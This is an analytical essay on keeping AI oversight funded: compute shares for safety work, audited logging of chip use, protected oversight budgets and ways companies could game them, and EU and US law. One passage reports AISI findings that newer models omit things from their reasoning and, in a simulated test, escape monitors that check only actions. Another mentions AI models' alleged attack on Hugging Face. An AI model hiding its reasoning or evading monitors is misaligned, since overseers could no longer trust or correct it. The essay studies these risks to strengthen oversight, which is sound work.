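In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, and research driven by AI systems used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, want at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

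The 6% is a share of research computing, so safety's share of all computing was smaller. Safety research took 4.5% of the total if research took three-quarters of it, or 3% if research took half. OpenAI's 20% pledge was a share of all the computing power it had secured, so the two percentages are not comparable. The 6% presumably excludes classifiers that check customers' traffic, so Anthropic could double that monitoring or switch it off without changing the published figure.

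The figure also depends on which projects Anthropic's staff label as safety work. Gan notes that these labels are "best-effort". Projects that make a model both safer and easier to sell are hard to classify.

Figures from a single week can mislead even if the labels are right. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research, including 6,000 for safety. A large training run then ends, and the company moves 40,000 of the research chips to serving customers. Safety's share of research rises from 6% to 10%, although the safety team still has 6,000 chips. Anthropic published its estimate two months after the week it covers. An estimate for one week cannot show whether Anthropic cuts safety work at the end of a quarter or in a bad year. To show that, Anthropic would have to repeat the measurement on dates it did not choose.

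### What outsiders may publish

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk staff's. The evaluators would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like these.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much independent evaluators might have to leave out. It examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that redactions had been made. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

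Disclosing the share of customer traffic a company monitors would give rivals little help in building a better model. Concern about helping rivals is therefore a poor reason to withhold that figure, though it is a reasonable concern about research methods.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments set up confidential reporting of how companies distribute their computing power, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals alone would protect commercial secrets, but they could hide one company's cut to oversight. If five companies used equal amounts of computing power for oversight and one halved its amount, the industry total would fall by only 10%.

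Chan and colleagues discuss the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A company may be able to check its agents' work but choose not to because of the cost. Of the measures they propose, the distribution of computing power is relatively easy to collect. Looking back at how well oversight caught real errors takes the most effort but reveals more about whether the spending worked.

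### Logging every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to publish computing figures regularly and have an auditor check them. The aim is to verify a slowdown in which companies move chips from research on more capable models, mostly to serving customers. The same records could show whether a company was cutting its monitoring.

Each company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one hour's use of one AI chip). Each entry would record who ran the work, when, on what type of chip, and usually which model and data it involved. It would also classify the work as research and development, inference for customers, inference for the company's own staff, or monitoring.

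Each monitoring entry in the log would have to identify the workloads that the monitor checked. This detail matters most for oversight because auditors could use it to find customer traffic that no monitor had checked, so the log would measure coverage as well as spending. The log would also hold transcripts of what users and models wrote, except where a customer has arranged for the company not to keep its data. For those customers, auditors could confirm that a monitor ran but could not reread the traffic to see what it missed.

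The company would then convert its chip-hours into a single unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion ratios can considerably change monitoring's share of the total. Suppose a company spends 10,000 hours on monitoring with H100s and 10,000 hours on research with newer chips. Monitoring makes up a third of the total if the company counts each newer chip as two H100s, but only a fifth if it counts each as four. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

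Next, AI classifiers and human staff would separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Dean and Larsen count a project as capabilities research if it makes models at all more capable, even if it also improves safety. They admit that many cases are hard to decide, but their rule keeps the doubtful ones out of the safety category, whereas American health insurers gained by counting doubtful costs as improvements in care. The company would also estimate how much of its computing power sat idle, for instance because chips were down or not yet in use.

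Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These numbers are illustrative. The research part is close to Anthropic's estimate, since 4 points out of 68 is 5.9%. The monitoring part looks high, because safeguard classifiers in this example use about a fifth as much computing as serving customers does, while Anthropic reported roughly 1% for its newest classifiers on one large model. A company could publish a figure far below 4% and still have good monitoring.

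### Why the figures should carry liability

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the split every two weeks, which would make a temporary cut much harder to hide. If a company halved its monitoring for the last month of a quarter to reach a profit target, the cut would appear in at least one report and probably two, but an annual figure might barely change.

Each report would explain the method, estimate the error and list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The company would also randomly select perhaps 30 projects it had not labelled as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, and describe them in the report. If 10% of the computing labelled as other work really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise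 the mislabelled project from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports where misreporting has consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, requires large developers to publish, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect liability to work partly by leading chief executives and boards, who could face penalties for a false figure, to have their own staff check it first.

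The risk of a lawsuit or prosecution over misleading statements pushes companies to report figures accurately in financial filings. OpenAI faced no comparable risk when it announced its 20% pledge in a blog post. A regulator may not have checked the figures in a filing, though. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission nor any other regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy.

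Liability would not prevent every false report. Dean and Larsen think some executives might still lie, and staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. A company could also satisfy the measure but defeat its purpose without an outright lie. It might do capabilities research on computing power outside its own records, or put such research in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen recommend that each report state explicitly that the company did neither, which would make it harder to pass off a misleading report as an honest mistake.

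### An audit error as large as the oversight budget

Finally, an independent auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much to gain from cheating. They believe an audit with further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

That would be accurate enough for their purpose, because an error of 6% would not hide the changes in their example. There, capabilities work, including customer traffic used for training, falls from 66% of computing to 20% during a slowdown, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%.

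A 6% margin of error could hide a large cut in oversight. If the margin is 6% of the company's total computing power, it is larger than the 4% that goes to safeguard classifiers in the example. A company could then shut down its classifiers, relabel some research as monitoring and stay within the margin. If the margin is 6% of each category, the true figure for classifiers would be between about 3.8% and 4.2%, which would be precise enough. An audit of oversight would therefore need a separate error limit for monitoring.

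It would also need planted test cases and staffing records. Reviewers and incident staff use little computing power, so a company could dismiss them all with almost no change in its computing log.

### Which users of chips should give them up

Gan asks whether a regulator should take extra computing power for safety from serving customers or from research on more capable models. He models one developer over 18 months, as AI progresses from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

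Gan assumes an 18-month period in which, if nothing changes, the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so his results show what follows from that scenario and are not forecasts.

Safety research produces knowledge at a rate that depends on its share of computing, s. Compared with the rate at a 5% share, it is

y(s) = ½ + ½ √(s / 0.05)

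Half of the learning needs no computing power of its own, for example because staff learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power, so each extra chip adds less than the one before. Raising the share from 5% to 14.8% increases learning by 36%.

The risk of catastrophe at any moment is

λ = (h + kv) e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model at the current capability level, k is the danger of each further step in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the safety knowledge built up so far. Slower progress means more months of exposure to h, but more time to learn before each step. Knowledge reduces all later risk, so it helps most when the developer gains it early.

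In the main version of the model, customers' benefit grows with the square root of the computing power they get, so cutting their share from 45% to i reduces that benefit by a fraction 1 − √(i / 0.45). Gan's main case lets the regulator reduce customers' total benefit over the 18 months by up to 11.5%. If their share is held constant over that period, it can be as low as 35.2%, which leaves 14.8% for safety.

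| Use of computing for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout, with the extra taken from customers | 57.7% |
| More than a third at first, then falling to 5%, with the extra taken from customers | 51.0% |
| Best schedule that may also slow capability research | 50.1% to 51.0% |

If the starting risk is 25% instead, the early schedule in the third row reduces it to about 14%.

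The range in the last row depends on what happens to research chips once the developer has finished its most capable model. Slowing research harms customers more if they can use those chips immediately, because it delays their access. Gan finds that customers should supply the extra chips if they could eventually use more than 63.5% of all computing. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute too.

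The 63.5% figure falls to 42.9% or rises to 239.9% when Gan changes his assumption about how quickly the benefit of extra computing tapers off for customers. If the figure is above 100%, research should contribute whatever customers can use. The same applies in his main case if research starts with more than 64% of computing. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing costs in early 2026 went to things other than paying customers, so Gan concludes from those accounts that the extra computing should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%.

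Unlike the safety research in this model, monitoring protects people only while it runs. A company that spent heavily on monitors for six months and then switched them off would keep little of the benefit, so the advice to spend early does not apply. The company still has to choose whether to take the computing from customers or from research. With 27% of computing serving paying customers, taking one more percentage point for monitoring from them would cut their supply by 3.7%, compared with a 1.4% cut to the other 73% if it came from there.

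### Fixing a share in advance

Gan tests how much a regulator would lose by fixing a share now instead of waiting until researchers know which safety methods work. He considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works, varying how productive it is, whether its results still hold for stronger models and whether it also speeds up capability research. The regulator chooses constant shares before learning which possibility is true.

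In the ten cases where safety research does not speed up capability research, the early choice does almost as well as an informed one, with a chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher. The range of shares that customers can bear is the same in all ten, and the best choice within it barely changes. When safety research does speed up capability research, the chance of catastrophe can be 5.9 percentage points higher with the early choice than with an informed one, if customers' losses are limited to 11.5% and customers can use the freed chips immediately.

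This supports committing early more strongly than it supports a constant share, because Gan compares the early choice only with other constant shares. In his main case, a schedule that starts high and then declines lowers the chance of catastrophe by a further 6.7 points, far more than the regulator gains by waiting to choose a better constant share. A regulator could also commit to a declining schedule in advance. Gan assumes throughout that the regulator can see how the developer uses its chips and enforce the split, which no outsider can do at present.

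### Federal agencies and their repair backlogs

American government agencies are an example of organisations that must report neglected work but need not pay for it. Under SFFAS 42, a 2012 standard from the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, agencies must estimate each year how much maintenance and repair they have put off. They report the amount at the start and end of the year, explain large changes and describe how they prioritise the work. The estimates appear as supplementary information, which auditors examine less closely than the main accounts.

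The Government Accountability Office estimates that the backlog more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, from about $170 billion to about $370 billion. Higher construction costs and changes in how agencies make their estimates explain some of the increase, so the amount of neglected work has probably grown more slowly than the dollar figure. The backlog might have grown faster if agencies had not had to report it.

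Reporting may have helped attract some money. In 2020 Congress passed the Great American Outdoors Act, which provided up to $1.9 billion a year for five years, largely for overdue repairs in national parks and on other public land. Even the full $9.5 billion would have covered less than 3% of the 2024 backlog.

Agencies depend on Congress for their budgets, so the managers who report a backlog often cannot pay to clear it. An AI company's managers can usually find the money for oversight, and a bad figure could lead customers to leave or insurers to raise premiums. Publicity could therefore have more effect on an AI company, but only if the people reading the figures have a reason to care about them.

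The federal standard makes agencies estimate the work they have not done, which the computing reports do not include. An AI company could similarly report how many flagged cases have waited too long for review, and how many of its models have changed since anyone last tested their monitors. A harmful cut would make those figures worse, but a company that found a cheaper way to do the same checks could spend less without worsening them.

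## A protected oversight budget for an AI company, worked through

In its last good year, the example company from earlier sections had revenue of $400 million, an oversight budget of $10 million, other costs of $350 million and a profit of $40 million. Its agents took 20 billion actions, such as opening a file or sending a payment, so oversight cost $0.50 per 1,000 actions. The earlier example of dilution counted one billion larger actions at one cent each, which also comes to $10 million. This rate of $0.50 per 1,000 actions can serve as the budget's driver. Multiplying it by the number of actions gives the amount the company needs.

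Then a price war begins. The agents take 30 billion actions, but the average price falls from $20 to $12 per 1,000, so revenue drops to $360 million. Cheaper computing and savings elsewhere reduce other costs to $314 million, which leaves $46 million before oversight. At $0.50 per 1,000 actions, the company now needs to spend $15 million on oversight. Its managers still want to report a profit of $40 million, which they can do only by spending no more than $6 million on oversight.

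### The bad year under four arrangements

Without protection, managers can spend as much or as little on oversight as they like. A share-of-revenue floor requires them to spend at least 2.5% of revenue on it. Under a one-way account, the company collects $10 million of the year's revenue through an oversight charge and refunds whatever it does not spend on oversight. The charge is fixed in advance, based on a forecast of 20 billion actions.

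The last arrangement is an outside reserve with limits on payouts. The company has paid 1% of its revenue into a trust for a little over two years, and the trust holds $9 million. In a bad year the company must still pay the first $10 million of oversight costs itself, and the trust pays the rest. If oversight spending falls below $0.50 per 1,000 actions, the company may not pay dividends or bonuses or buy back shares.

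In this example, managers cut oversight if the cut would raise profit towards the target, but not if it would trigger the payout limits. The company also owes no tax and pays all its bills within the year, which keeps the cash figures simple.

| Arrangement | Oversight spending | Per 1,000 actions | Reported profit | Cash added to the company's own accounts | Yearly chance of a serious incident |
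|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $6 million | $0.20 | $40 million | $40 million | 4.2% |
| Floor of 2.5% of revenue | $9 million | $0.30 | $37 million | $37 million | 3.3% |
| One-way account fixed at $10 million | $10 million | $0.33 | $36 million | $36 million | 3.0% |
| Outside reserve with payout limits | $15 million | $0.50 | $31 million | $36 million, while the trust loses $5 million | 1.5% |

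The last column uses the dilution example's assumptions, so risk grows with use and oversight prevents fewer incidents as spending per action falls. With no oversight, the chance of an incident would be 6%. Full oversight costs $9 million more than no protection and reduces the expected loss by $16.2 million. If the company bears only half of that loss, full oversight saves it $8.1 million, which is less than the extra $9 million, so the company would still gain by making the cut.

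Revenue drops by a tenth while use grows by half, so the floor falls when the company needs more oversight. The one-way account does slightly better, but only because the company fixed the charge before its prices fell. Neither the floor nor the account gives managers a reason to spend the extra $5 million.

The company could improve the one-way account by charging customers for oversight per action. At $0.50 per 1,000 actions, the charge would bring in $15 million in the bad year without anyone renegotiating it. The charge could be part of the $12 price, so customers wouldn't have to pay more. Profit would be $31 million whether managers spent the $15 million or refunded some of it, so they would gain nothing by cutting oversight. Unlike the trust, this version provides no extra cash, and the company's own accounts would grow by only $31 million.

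Money spent from the trust still counts as an expense, so without the payout limits managers could spend $6 million on oversight, leave the trust untouched and report $40 million of profit. The trust also wouldn't last long. If use grew by 50% the next year, oversight would cost $22.5 million, and the company's $10 million plus the $4 million left in the trust would cover less than two-thirds of it. The company would have about a year to raise its prices or find cheaper ways to monitor.

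### Rules for the rate, the trust and bonuses

The payout limits have a flaw if managers earn their bonuses by reaching the $40 million target. Managers who pay for full oversight miss the target and lose the bonus, but if they cut oversight to reach it, the limits block the bonus anyway. Since they get no bonus either way, they still have an incentive to cut oversight because reaching the target pleases investors.

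The company can fix this by basing bonuses on profit before oversight costs. The target becomes $50 million and the result is $46 million, however much managers spend on oversight. Publishing the oversight budget on its own line would let investors see why profit fell.

Managers should not set the rate per action, because they could meet any requirement by lowering it. An outside engineer could propose the rate each year, and a committee of independent directors could approve it. An insurer that pays for incidents would also be a good judge, since it loses money if the rate is too low and loses customers if the rate is too high.

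The rate should fall when the company finds a cheaper method that catches as much. The company could test this by running the old and new monitors side by side on planted test cases. Suppose the old monitor catches 90% of them and the new one is just as good. The company would need about 2,800 cases for each monitor to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no more than 2 percentage points worse, accepting a 5% chance of error. That is far more than the few hundred needed to reveal a large drop, but computers can generate and run most of the cases.

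A method can also pass its first test and later become less effective. If the new monitor costs $0.30 per 1,000 actions, the rate could fall to $0.40 after it passes the first test, and to $0.30 only after it passes a second test six months later that uses new kinds of attack. For 30 billion actions, the requirement would fall from $15 million to $12 million and then to $9 million. The company would keep the saving, so it would have a reason to look for better methods. If the monitors start missing more planted cases, the committee should raise the rate.

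An outside trustee should release money only after an auditor has confirmed the number of actions and the company has spent its own $10 million. The US nuclear regulator gets 30 working days to object to most early payments from a decommissioning trust. An AI company investigating an incident cannot wait six weeks, so the trustee could pay the first $1 million immediately and check the bills afterwards.

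The auditor would also check what the company spent, how many planted test cases its monitors caught and how long flagged cases waited for review.

### Ways around each arrangement

A company can meet the revenue floor by relabeling product work as oversight, much as some health insurers relabeled other spending as quality improvement. It can also lower the floor by moving revenue to a sister company. If a sister company sold the agents to customers and passed on only half the price, the example company's revenue would fall to $180 million and its floor to $4.5 million. To prevent this, the floor would have to apply to the whole group's sales.

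Under the one-way account, a utility like PG&E wants a high forecast because its customers pay for it on top of their other charges. An AI company has to fund oversight out of a market price, so it would prefer a low forecast. It could forecast 12 billion actions instead of 20 billion and promise only $6 million. Charging per action removes the forecast, but the company could then lower the charge by changing what it counts as an action.

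Suppose the company redesigns its agents so that one action opens ten files instead of one. The number of actions and the required spending both fall, although the agents do the same work. Whenever the company changes its software, the auditor should recount a sample using the previous year's definition of an action. A flat rate per action would also let the company check millions of harmless file openings and ignore payments. Setting separate rates for different kinds of action would help, as would planting test cases among the riskiest actions.

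Because payout limits depend on when the auditor measures, a company that knew the date could monitor everything that week and much less during the rest of the quarter. The auditor should therefore choose dates at random. The limits also would not stop the company from replacing managers' bonuses with higher fixed salaries.

### Waste

The revenue floor wastes the most money in good years. If the company's revenue rose by half because it charged more for the same 20 billion actions, the floor would require $15 million of oversight spending when the company would need only $10 million.

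A one-way account is less wasteful because the company can refund what it doesn't need. The head of the oversight team might still rush to spend the balance in December to avoid a smaller allowance next year.

Holding $9 million in the reserve costs shareholders $540,000 a year, or about 5% of the ordinary oversight budget, if they require a return of 10% and the trust's safe investments earn 4%. That is a modest price for a year's protection if bad years come fairly often, but poor value if they come once in 30 years.

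Failing to update the rate would be the most expensive mistake. If monitoring costs fell to $0.05 per 1,000 actions and the required rate stayed at $0.50, the company would have to spend $15 million on work that costs $1.5 million.

### Whether monitoring will get cheaper

A $10 million budget would still be enough in the bad year if the cost per 1,000 actions fell by a third, to $0.33. The cost of Anthropic's classifiers fell by much more than that in a year. But those classifiers detect people misusing a model. A company that sells agents must also detect when an agent does something nobody asked for, which seems to be getting harder.

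The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the most capable models before release. Companies typically monitor one frontier AI agent with another, which reads the first agent's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI researchers report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

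That text may become less useful. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to. In a simulated test environment, they escaped undetected much more often than earlier models when a monitor checked only their actions.

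The tests were demanding because the researchers gave explicit instructions to leave things out and, in the escape test, used a version of one leading model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. The results are therefore better evidence for the claim that cheap monitoring will miss more than for the claim that monitoring will stop working.

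AISI's findings are about detection rather than cost, but they affect what a company has to buy. If an agent's reasoning reveals less, the company may have to examine the agent's actions more closely, with a stronger model or more human reviewers. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work, so an outside engineer would find it hard to predict next year's rate.

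Separate rates would let the company update the cost of each kind of monitoring separately. Suppose its $0.50 per 1,000 actions consists of $0.20 for catching misuse by customers and $0.30 for watching the agents. If the first cost halves and the second doubles, the total rises to $0.70, and oversight in the bad year costs $21 million. A company that looked only at the falling price of classifiers would expect the total to fall.

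### What one company can do alone

The company can set up a trust, change its bonus formula, publish its rate per action and let outsiders test its monitors without a new law. Anthropic has already promised independent evaluators access similar to what its own staff have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

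Access for evaluators costs little compared with the oversight itself. In the bad year, a rival with no protected oversight budget spends $9 million (2.5% of revenue) less than a company with full oversight, and could use the saving to cut prices again. A careful company could probably withstand this for a year or two, but not for as long as the price war might last.

A rule for every seller would remove that advantage. It could also define what counts as an action, which no single company can do for its rivals, and create a shared record of incidents that insurers could use to set premiums. Companies might struggle to agree on a minimum oversight charge themselves, because competitors who agree on part of their price could be breaking competition law. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is true of the company's own monitoring, but a common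 charge might need one.

### What existing laws and promises require

None of the main texts in Europe or the United States sets an amount, a share of revenue or a staffing ratio for AI oversight.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
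| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Businesses that use these systems must assign capable people to oversee them |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Has applied since 2 August 2026, with little effect so far | Developers must monitor high-risk systems after selling them |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Signatories must give staff adequate people, money and computing power |
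| California's SB 53 | In force | Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee |
| Three proposals in the US Congress | Not law | A federal regulator and government evaluations |

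The AI Act's three articles cover only systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide whom to hire. An agent that files expense claims would normally fall outside them. Article 26 comes closest to a rule on resources. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people who oversee a system must have competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". But the article also leaves businesses free to organise their own resources. A business that gave one well-trained person too much to watch would probably be breaking the rule, but nobody could say at what workload the breach began.

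*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, set the later dates for Articles 14 and 26. The 2027 date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The dates were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026.

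Article 72 is in another part of the Act, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not yet apply. The amendment also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A company that often updates its agents is unlikely to stay exempt for long.

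The amendment gives the EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI companies directly, powers that would be well suited to enforcing a protected budget. Its officials may inspect a company's books and appoint outside auditors. If a company under investigation offers a commitment, such as monitoring a stated share of its agents' actions, the AI Office can make the commitment binding and fine the company for breaking it. To force a company to comply, the office can also charge it up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the example company, the maximum would be about $55,000 a day, and at that rate the charges would take more than five months to cancel out a $9 million saving.

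The code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a budget. It requires management to oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing power, which must be appropriate to the risks. Companies that sign the code still decide what is appropriate, although the EU can now question their judgement. European Parliament Research notes that following the code also gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would.

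SB 53 requires only frontier model developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, so the example company would not need one. If it developed frontier models, it would still have to publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but none of these duties sets an oversight budget. A larger company that broke its published framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which may be less than it saved by breaking it.

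In the White House accord, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised more than the monitoring and outside audits mentioned earlier. They also promised to have an internal team check that the monitoring works and to have independent directors receive the reports, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The people in these roles could run a protected budget. In the example, the directors could approve the rate per action, and the outside auditor could plant the test cases.

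A company could keep every promise in the accord while monitoring 1% of its traffic, as long as the monitoring worked as intended. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

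Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three proposals in Congress, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The article mentions no minimum spending on oversight in any of the proposals. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to budgets because it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to outsiders. If this liability raised the example company's share of the loss from half to all, each dollar spent on oversight would save the company $1.80 instead of 90 cents, at least until the damages exceeded its assets.

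### Insurers, courts and customers

Even without a new law, lawsuits may increase a company's share of the loss. Duball reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' attack on Hugging Face. The plaintiffs argue that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. If they win, other companies would have a stronger reason to pay for oversight and buy insurance.

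A fair premium for full cover in the bad year would be $9 million with full oversight and $25.2 million with only $6 million of oversight. The $16.2 million difference is much more than the $9 million managers save by cutting oversight. But insurers commonly set premiums once a year, so a manager who cut oversight in March could report the saving this year and the higher premium would not come due until the next, perhaps under a successor. An insurer could prevent this by adjusting the premium every quarter, using the auditor's figures for actions and planted test cases.

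Large customers can act faster if their contracts let them leave when monitoring falls below an agreed level. If each lost dollar of sales still costs the company 50 cents of profit, customers who account for 5% of revenue could cancel the whole $9 million saving by leaving. Businesses in Europe will have their own reason to insist on such terms, because Article 26 makes them responsible for monitoring the high-risk systems they use. Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* that they cannot pass this risk on to their suppliers.

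Contracts are weakest in a price war. The company could offer customers a 2% discount to waive their right to leave, much as Florida's condominium owners saved money by waiving their reserves. People the agents might harm would have no say. An insurer is less likely to agree to such a deal, because it would pay for the harm.

### The case against a legal minimum

Mandates can do more harm than good. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that this year's amendment allowed more time but fixed neither problem. A fixed amount for oversight could be worse than the Act's vague duties, because a court can interpret "necessary support" in light of new technology, while a rate of $0.50 stays the same until someone changes it. This is a strong objection to writing the rate into law, but a weaker one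 to a law that requires a company to have a rate and leaves outside engineers to revise it.

Some of the money would also go to lawyers and paperwork. Mills cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. For a company with one such system, the higher figure is about 4% of annual revenue if that revenue is €1 million, and about 0.01% if it is €400 million.

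The EU has already relaxed one duty in the AI Act, partly because it found the duty a burden, particularly on smaller companies. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. Under the amendment, they need only take measures to support that understanding. The change reduces paperwork, but it also weakens a rule that could have protected the training of people who oversee AI.

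According to Duball, Trump objects that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. This is a good reason to doubt that a regulator could set the rate without help. But an auditor can count actions and plant test cases without understanding how a model works inside.

The burden on small companies is a harder problem. A start-up whose agents take 200 million actions a year would need $100,000 of oversight at the example company's rate. If an audit also cost $100,000, it would double the start-up's bill but add only 1% to the example company's $10 million. A legal minimum could therefore apply only to companies whose agents take more than a certain number of actions, perhaps one billion a year. Revenue would be a poor threshold, because a company that charges very little can still run many agents. The count would have to cover the whole corporate group, or a large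 company could escape the rule by dividing its agents among subsidiaries.
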